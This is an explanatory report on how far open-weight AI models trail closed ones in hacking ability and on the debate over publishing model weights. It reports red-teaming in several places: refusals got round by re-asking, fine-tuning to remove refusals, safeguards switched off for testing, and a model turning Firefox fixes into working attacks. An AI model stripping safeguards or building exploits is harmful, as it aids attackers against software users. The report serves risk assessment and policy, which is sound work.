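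The scores are uncertain too. Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score was 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score was 148.4, GPT-5 had already beaten it in August 2025, and the lag was more than eight months. If it was 159.3, Kimi K2.6 was ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest model OpenAI had released by then. The lag is less uncertain than this if the scores of all models tend to be wrong in the same direction, as the similar shape of their ranges suggests, but there is still reason to distrust a lag stated to the day.

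The lag also varies between skills. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, cited outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months.

### AISI's cyber tests of July 2026

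AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first analysis of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The analysis put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

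One part of the test used short tasks that each required a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. AISI has 96 of these tasks and used 70 so that it could compare the results with earlier results. It judged that 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners and 8 required an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

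At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and cross without human help. In "The Last Ones", the attacker starts inside a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when released.

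AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks, because there are fewer ranges. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

At the developers' advertised prices, the open-weight models were much cheaper.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full run of 100 million tokens | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2); $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
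| Tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved | $15.17 each | $6.12 each |
| Tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved | $12.50 each | $0.28 each |

An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help with tasks that a model solves occasionally, but not with tasks beyond its ability. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

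AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to get the best out of them. The ranges overstate how well all the models would do in real attacks, because nobody defended the simulated networks and setting off an alarm did not count against a model.

### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI cautioned in July that its estimate might not hold for the next generation of models. In April 2026, two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and no open-weight model had yet matched them. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

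The first model to match Mythos Preview was another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did so within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs, which no earlier model had managed, and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos. Both companies had already been working towards the same abilities, so Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos could delay their spread only until OpenAI or others released comparable models.

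Open-weight models took longer. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in the summer. On one benchmark, models had to write exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, the most serious result. Kimi K3 produced none in 41 attempts, while the most capable models averaged 20, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. Kimi K3 had come close to the best closed models on general tests, so it was much further behind in this skill than in general ability.

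GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published on 28 August, narrowed the gap. According to Z.ai's own figures, quoted in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it was slightly better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but still behind both at exploiting them. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, while GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4 about ten weeks earlier. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

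Epoch AI's cybersecurity index suggests that this was a little early. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162. The best closed models of October scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag than AISI's July estimate, but much of the difference arises because Epoch AI measured the lag from October. Measured from the day Z.ai published the weights, GLM-5.3 was four to six months behind, which is within AISI's range.

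In December AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than "The Last Ones". AISI concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had "broadly held". Faisal (2026) gives the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
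| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus software and other basic protections; the attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 runs; reached step 20 of 23 on average | Completed 2 of 10 runs; reached step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced: the attacker starts outside without a password, and the machines have current updates | Completed 1 of 10 runs | Completed none; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
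| Zero Energy: a well-secured network with no planted way in | Completed none of 12 runs | Completed none of 12 runs |

The result supports calling the two models comparable, but not ranking one above the other. With so few runs, they could differ a good deal without the test showing it. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Each successful run with Kimi cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, the average cost per success would be about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Both are small compared with a skilled intruder's salary. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used Kimi as Moonshot offered it, and Kimi didn't refuse any requests.

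Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published the weights nearly two weeks later. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as the withheld model, Mythos Preview, then an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview within seven months, and GLM-5.3 came close in less than five. These figures are the closest thing to a measurement of how long others take to match a model after its developer withholds it.

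The best closed models had improved again by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest range in every completed run. AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027. A stable lag therefore gives defenders about the same number of months each time, but the open-weight models that arrive at the end of it are more dangerous.

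### Equal scores and equal usefulness

Two models with the same score may differ in the work they can do. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip and AI industries, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its benchmark results. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 different because these models can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow. They also warn against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects what its makers wanted to test at the time.

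Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports, and gave them about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The closed models did best on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models had trouble even with those. The difference was clearer than a lag of three or four months on an index would suggest. Interconnects likewise suspects that a popular public index represents the true frontier poorly, and that the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do valuable tasks that the index does not cover.

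The scores sometimes understate what people can do with an older model. A harness, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work, can make up for a weaker model. According to Aspen Digital, the security researcher Niels Provos used a harness with commercially available Claude models to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's findings. The security company Aisle says it has matched Mythos on some programs with widely available models. Such demonstrations are easier when the researcher already knows a flaw exists, so they may exaggerate how well the older models would do on unfamiliar code.

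A model also doesn't have to match the best one to be useful for misuse. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3, which was months behind the frontier at the time, analyze security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published in source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

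Every measured lag starts from the day a closed model became known. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as DeepMind did with Gopher. If a laboratory keeps a model private for three months before announcing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the announcement, the real lag is seven months. Followers have private models too, but Z.ai and Moonshot each held back their latest weights for only about two weeks after launch.

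Keeping a model secret may also delay competitors. Until its developer announces the result, they have no proof that it can be done, and they can't buy the model's answers. Nearly all the measured lags come from models that the public could use or at least read about, so they may be too short for a model kept completely secret. Few cases can test this, because a model has to become known before anyone can say when others matched it. Secrecy also doesn't protect against competitors who are already working on the same idea, as happened with GPT-5.5.

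### Copying or independent work

A laboratory that trained on Claude's answers (distillation) and one that made the same discoveries by itself would look the same on the chart, so the lag does not show how followers caught up. Developers need to know, because withholding a model or hiding its reasoning can lengthen the lag if followers catch up mostly through distillation. If they rely mostly on independent research, these measures will annoy customers and gain little time.

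The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weak at exploits even if it matches Western models on ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the answers would be rare in any harvested data. AISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so its tests covered abilities that distillers could barely reach.

Later models make this explanation less convincing. GLM-5.3 wrote far better exploits than its predecessor only weeks after Kimi K3 failed, although Z.ai had got little of use from Claude Fable 5. But Z.ai had also drawn on another American company's model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro still equalled Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. Either Moonshot removed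 too little, or a model can attack a network mostly with general programming and planning skills. Distillers can get those skills from harmless-looking requests, and independent researchers can develop them on their own.

Open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview in the usual time, even though few outsiders could collect its answers. They may have learned from GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities and was on sale from late April, or from no other model. The case therefore doesn't show whether copying helped them catch up.

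Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their defences in the autumn of 2026, too late to affect most of the work on Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the open-weight models of 2027 fall further behind, distillation will look more important than it does now, unless their developers also ran short of chips.

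## How developers judge whether to publish weights

A developer that withholds a model's weights can expect an open-weight model of similar ability within months, even if nobody copies the original. Publishing the weights removes that delay and can't be undone. It also lets other people study, change and run the model themselves, which some developers want on principle and others because it helps their business.

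### The case for publishing

Supporters of publishing weights usually argue first that it lets outsiders scrutinize the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that researchers, auditors and journalists who hold the weights can examine a model more deeply than its customers can, and that outsiders have often found problems in digital products that the developers missed. Outsiders can also test attacks with the same tools a real attacker would use.

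Some safety research can't be done through a chat window. Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it. To repeat an experiment later, they need the same model to still be available, but companies regularly retire closed models. One team that simulated online behavior, including abuse, had to use models without safety filters because most closed services would have suppressed the output.

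Local copies keep sensitive data private and let small firms compete. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) cites a test at a Boston hospital where Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases. Companies that build on the Llama 2 models don't have to pay to train them, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate would have cost about $6 million in rented chips.

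A broader argument for publishing weights concerns power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do for everyone who uses it, and can withdraw it. In June 2026, after a US export-control order, Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers worldwide. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments could use access restrictions as political leverage over the industry. In *Open Language Models*, a 2026 lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert lists an older value from the free-software movement among the reasons people want open models: "Why should anyone get to control the world's most powerful technologies?" Lambert helped build the OLMo models, whose developers publish the data and code as well as the weights.

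Supporters of publishing weights also expect it to help defenders more than attackers. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Closed models sometimes refuse to help defenders. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an attack that users of a closed model launched by accident. Guardrails stopped other closed models from helping the defenders, and an open-weight model helped instead.

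Some of these benefits are smaller than they sound. People need the training data, not just the weights, to find out how a model picked up a bias. Publishing weights also does little to reduce concentration in the chip market. Supporters of open models have commercial motives as well as principles. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* accepts the arguments about power and variety but notes that Nvidia, which campaigns for open models, gains when many companies train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Opponents of open models have interests too. Lawfare repeats a claim from a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

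### The case against

Opponents reply that a developer can correct almost any mistake made with a closed model, but almost none after publishing the weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close it again. This favours waiting when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. But the hospital and the defenders go without the model in the meantime, and the people who lose out this way are rarely the ones who decide.

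The developer also can't monitor use of published weights, so it can't trace an incident to a user or learn from one attack how to prevent another. Licences that forbid certain uses are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Labels on AI-generated text and images are also unreliable, because whoever runs the model can usually switch the labelling off.

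Opponents of publishing weights doubt that it will help defenders more than attackers in computer security. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to guard every way in and may not trust an unreliable AI tool on critical systems. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, interprets early polling of experts as a growing consensus that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

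Supporters and opponents of publishing weights agree that nobody can recall them once they are published and that users can remove a model's safeguards. They disagree about how much harm publication adds when people already have search engines, hacking tools and earlier models.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues call that added harm marginal risk. They propose assessing it in six steps adapted from threat modelling in computer security, and they applied the steps to two threats. The table gives their answers for the first, the automated search for software flaws.

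| Step | What the assessor establishes | Answer for automated flaw-finding, February 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups and states search for flaws they can exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with odd inputs until it fails |
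| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Defenders use the same tools, build several layers of protection, and pay outsiders who report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add to steps 2 and 3 | No known case of an attacker succeeding at this with an open model |
| 5. New defences | How easily society can respond to the addition | Models can improve fuzzers, explain malicious code and watch running systems for attacks |
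| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them, and the balance does not shift dramatically |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from the first threat was low. For the second, fake sexual images of real people, they followed the same steps and reached the opposite conclusion, because open models had made these images much easier for non-experts to produce, real victims existed, and a plausible defence was hard to find. The test therefore doesn't favour openness by design. When they applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six could be right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models added to it.

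By late 2026 several answers in the table were out of date. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Epoch AI then used GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, to build working attacks on Firefox, and the attacker who broke into South Korean banks reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Step 4 is therefore no longer empty, but none of this evidence measures how much damage open models have added.

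The answer also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues doubted that the developer of a closed model could tell a criminal's search for flaws from a legitimate one. Closed models have since become harder to misuse in some tests, such as Anthropic's comparison of Claude with GLM-5.3. An open-weight model now adds more risk than before compared with a well-guarded closed model of equal skill, but it may add almost none compared with the open-weight models already online. Uren (2026) makes a version of the second comparison in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that restricting closed models can no longer keep these skills from attackers, so organisations should prepare for attackers to have them.

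Step 6 has become the weakest part of the original analysis. Defenders have the best closed models, but the Firefox attacks exploited the days between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it. Better tools for finding flaws don't shorten that delay by themselves. As of late 2026, it seems fair to say that open-weight models add a real risk of cheaper and more widely available attacks, though the size of that risk is unknown.

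Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only known threats and doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing weights or the drawbacks of withholding them. Its results can therefore inform a release decision but aren't a sufficient basis for one.

### Monitoring in place of restriction

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a government study of powerful open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) judged the models by their marginal risk. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against agreed benchmarks, and be ready to act, if necessary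 by restricting access to models. It recommended tracking, among other things, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

NTIA recognised that monitoring might reveal evidence of danger only after someone had built or released the dangerous model. Monitoring works best when the next step can be undone, and publishing weights can't be. The lag between closed and open models reduces this problem when a closed model shows the dangerous ability first.

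President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. By that July, Özcan and colleagues saw growing support in the White House for making the United States a leader in open-weight AI. Nobel and colleagues criticise NTIA and Trump's AI Action Plan for focusing on weights and largely ignoring the other parts of a model, such as the training data. A developer can open or close each part separately.

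Much of the monitoring that NTIA wanted is now happening. CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models, and AISI and Epoch AI measure the lag. But there is still no way to act on the results. Zhang notes that official bodies describe restricting a release as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to do it.

American policy still leaves the decision to publish weights mostly to developers. The federal government's most forceful step of 2026, the June order, applied to two closed models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints, since the developer loses control once the weights are public. In August the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* attacked a proposed law for binding the leading closed laboratories while letting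 anyone post any open model online. The House chairs who investigated Chinese models in November wanted to limit where Americans use them and to fund American alternatives.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI decided to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Most developers had judged the risk of a release by counting how often the model refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of the risk from a copy whose refusals someone has removed. OpenAI attacked its own model before releasing it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) set out two questions. The first, about absolute risk, was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model until it reached the level of danger that OpenAI calls "High". The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do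 in biology.

In biology, a model reaches "High" when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with skilled staff, good training software, and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools.

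OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a general science test. For biology, OpenAI also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find mistakes inserted by another OpenAI model, o3. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the player must break into a system or crack a code to find hidden text.

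They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

- On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.
- On four further biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.
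- In hacking, training barely helped. The model stayed below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. It mostly failed through general clumsiness, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well, or nearly as well, as the version OpenAI planned to release, so OpenAI judged that publishing the weights would add little risk and published them.

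Wallace and colleagues list many weaknesses in their test. They did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added, which supports publishing. But a patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, because their training sets were small and contained no real unknown software flaws, their tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Some of the margins of error were several points wide, about as large as the differences between models.

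On one test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, the best models, open and closed, came within five points of the estimate for human experts. Zhang points out that when several rivals do equally well, the marginal risk of releasing one of them is lower, but the absolute risk is higher. He also complains that developers rarely say which attacker their tests represent, and proposes that they specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. OpenAI's test described its attacker more clearly than most. It also assumed a rich attacker, so a good result was also evidence about poorer ones.

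The test measured only what an attacker could do in 2025. The weights are still online, and training methods and the software around models have improved since then.

### Many small steps

Each release in a series can pass the marginal-risk test even if together they add up to a large risk. Suppose each new model raises some measure of danger by 5% over the last. No single release looks important, and a test as noisy as OpenAI's might not detect the difference. After ten releases the danger has risen by 63%, and after twenty it has more than doubled. Each developer can truthfully say it added little, because it compares its model with the one somebody else has just published.

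Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases reaches a dangerous level without any clear jump.

A supporter of the marginal test can reply that it measures the right thing for a single developer. If three equally capable models are already online, withholding a fourth protects nobody. Defences also improve between releases, so comparing a new model with the world of five years ago would exaggerate the danger. Both points are sound, but total risk can still rise. One developer can't solve this problem alone, so several developers have to respect a ceiling on risk, measured from a fixed starting point. OpenAI's "High" level is a ceiling of this kind, but it binds only OpenAI. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

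The jump in capability from one release to the next is also sometimes large. GLM-5.3, for example, was far better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, which a test of marginal risk would have shown if done honestly.

### The framework of Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI issued a framework for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 that August, and Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. In the framework, Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a model on four dimensions together.

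| Dimension | What it covers | What publishing the weights changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and the developer can't enforce limits |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every group gets the model at once, from ordinary users to well-funded teams |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | Assessors must count what a skilled team could get out of the model by fine-tuning it |
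| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders get the weights too and can build their own protection |

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three factors together outpace the fourth. Whether the same model is acceptable to release could therefore change from year to year, depending on how quickly software makers repair flaws and whether DNA suppliers screen their orders.

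Since publishing worsens the first two dimensions, the framework has a stricter limit on the third, so an open-weight model counts as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. For example, a developer that would accept a score of 60 on a hacking test for a closed model with filters and monitoring might have to set the limit at 50 for a model it plans to publish. These scores are invented for illustration. The framework has no numerical limits and relies on overall judgement, so two developers could follow it carefully and disagree about the same model.

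The result puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights if the risk stays acceptable even after others deliberately alter the model. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in steps, and in the red zone, it suspends the release. Tse and colleagues also call for worst-case tests on tampered models, like those OpenAI ran, and for regular reviews of whether the combined risk from individually acceptable releases has grown too high.

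One rule in the framework works against that last aim. It bases the amount of testing on how close a model is to the best closed models, with lighter checks for those well below. Because the best closed models keep improving, a model that is far behind them in 2028 could be more capable than any that existed in 2026 and still need only light checks.

The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release because Z.ai gave it to vetted security partners before publishing the weights. By the framework's reasoning, this early access matters less than how the model behaves after tampering, and Anthropic had cheaply removed nearly all of the model's refusals. Z.ai would show its intentions better by publishing results from its own tampering tests before its next release.

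The framework leaves out loss of control, which is when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this more likely than keeping them closed, and promise to add the risk if evidence appears. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that publishing weights does make it more likely. The defences proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assume that bad actors don't have the weights, so one careful company can't protect the world from a model that anyone can run carelessly.

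This objection has some force because it rests on the framework's own premise. A developer that can't monitor a published model or switch it off when people misuse it also can't do so when the model itself misbehaves. Evidence of this may also be hard to find, because nobody can see what happens on other people's machines, which is the framework's reason for worrying about misuse. But outsiders with the weights can look for signs of hidden goals that a company might miss or keep quiet about. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the omission reflects a lack of evidence more than evidence of safety.

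Özcan and colleagues had already proposed a tiered approach in 2025, in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety. Developers would have to show credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks before publishing weights. The framework is a little more permissive than their proposal, since its green zone asks only for broadly acceptable risk and it treats the added risk as minimal when a model only repeats what people can already get cheaply and easily. Evidence of safety is harder to produce than evidence of danger, because a failed attack, like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. If applied strictly, the 2025 proposal could therefore keep most frontier models closed.

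### A supporter reconsiders

Lambert has defended open models for years and dismissed several earlier alarms about them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert conceded that this case was more nuanced, because fears about GPT-4 had been largely hypothetical, while the world's software was plainly in a weak state.

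In early autumn he criticized his opponents again. He thought GLM-5.3 was by then roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, and more than a month after its weights appeared, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in the kind of risk. He added that his opponents had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure.

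A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. The flaws included one called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service where programmers store code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it.

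He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word, though he thought it still suited people who, like him, had already expected AI to bring difficulties. He now expected a turbulent period and a forced, expensive change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to the safety researchers who had described it that way. He still objected to words like "disaster". So far, the chaos had been limited to companies that run large digital products, and emergency teams were strained but working. He also noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox attack, for example, works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared.

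A rise in flaws and break-ins outside the laboratory persuaded him. Benchmark scores had not, because he had already accepted that GLM-5.3 was as capable as it would need to be to warrant the alarm. He is watching for a shift from technology companies working much harder to keep people safe to public infrastructure actually going down. He admits that he is not a security expert.

Black October is weaker evidence about open weights than its name suggests. Defenders often found the disclosed flaws and are repairing them, so a wave of disclosures can mean that defence is working. Closed models are also used to find flaws, and a count of disclosures doesn't show which kind of model was used. His earlier evidence, a quiet month after GLM-5.3's release, pointed the other way but also showed little, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims need time to notice an attack. Settling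 the dispute would take incident reports that name the model an attacker used and show whether an older or closed model would have worked as well.

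## Staged release and restricted access

A developer has options between keeping a model secret and publishing its weights. It can let people use the model without giving them its weights, limit access to users it has checked, or publish smaller versions first and watch for harm. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In 2026 Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos Preview for organisations that defend important software.

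### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges developers' release options in six levels. Irene Solaiman worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What a copier still lacks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | At most, read an announcement and see samples the developer picked | Everything, sometimes even the knowledge that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
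| Staged release | Use the versions released so far | The later, usually stronger versions | GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | Type requests into a website or app | The weights, and an easy way to collect answers in bulk | Midjourney's image generator |
| API access (a connection for other programs) | Build products on the model, test it automatically, sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's machines | The weights | GPT-3 |
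| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model | Often the training data or code | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also inspect the data and repeat the training | Only chips, money and experience | BLOOM, from a community of over 1,000 researchers |

Whether a model is hosted, offered through an API or downloadable, its developer can open access to everyone or limit it to selected people, which is called gating. Gating suits a hosted model because the developer can close an account. It works poorly for downloads because recipients can pass the files on, as happened when Meta's LLaMA leaked. Solaiman still sees some value in gating because it makes sharing harder.

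Staging also depends on good security. In 2022 Stability AI let people try its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Even an API reveals something about the model behind it. For example, outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by running standard tests through OpenAI's API.

Toby Shevlane (2022), then at the University of Oxford, named the middle of this range "structured access". *Structured Access* proposes treating an AI system as a tool that people can use at arm's length, and not only as information to pass on. The developer has to limit what people do with the system and stop them from altering or reverse-engineering it to remove those limits. Stopping them is very hard when the software runs on their own computers, so Shevlane prefers cloud services. These keep the weights from copiers, who can still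 use the model's answers for distillation.

### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI published only the smallest, with 124 million, and kept the training data private. It released the 355-million-weight version in May, the 774-million-weight version in August and the full model in November.

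OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI hoped to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners studied the versions already public.

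Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. They also complained that other researchers could not check its results without the full model.

In August 2019, shortly after the third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion weights. Neither had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues explain that they adapted the published code of another model, Grover. OpenAI had described its training data only in outline, so they rebuilt the collection. They gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes, extracted the English text, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. On most test sets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's original. Google provided the cloud computing, which they valued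 at about $50,000.

The students argued that a delay protects people only if the model is hard to rebuild. Two beginners had rebuilt it, they said, so many others could too. The students also argued that large language models were the best tool for recognising machine-written text, so defenders needed them.

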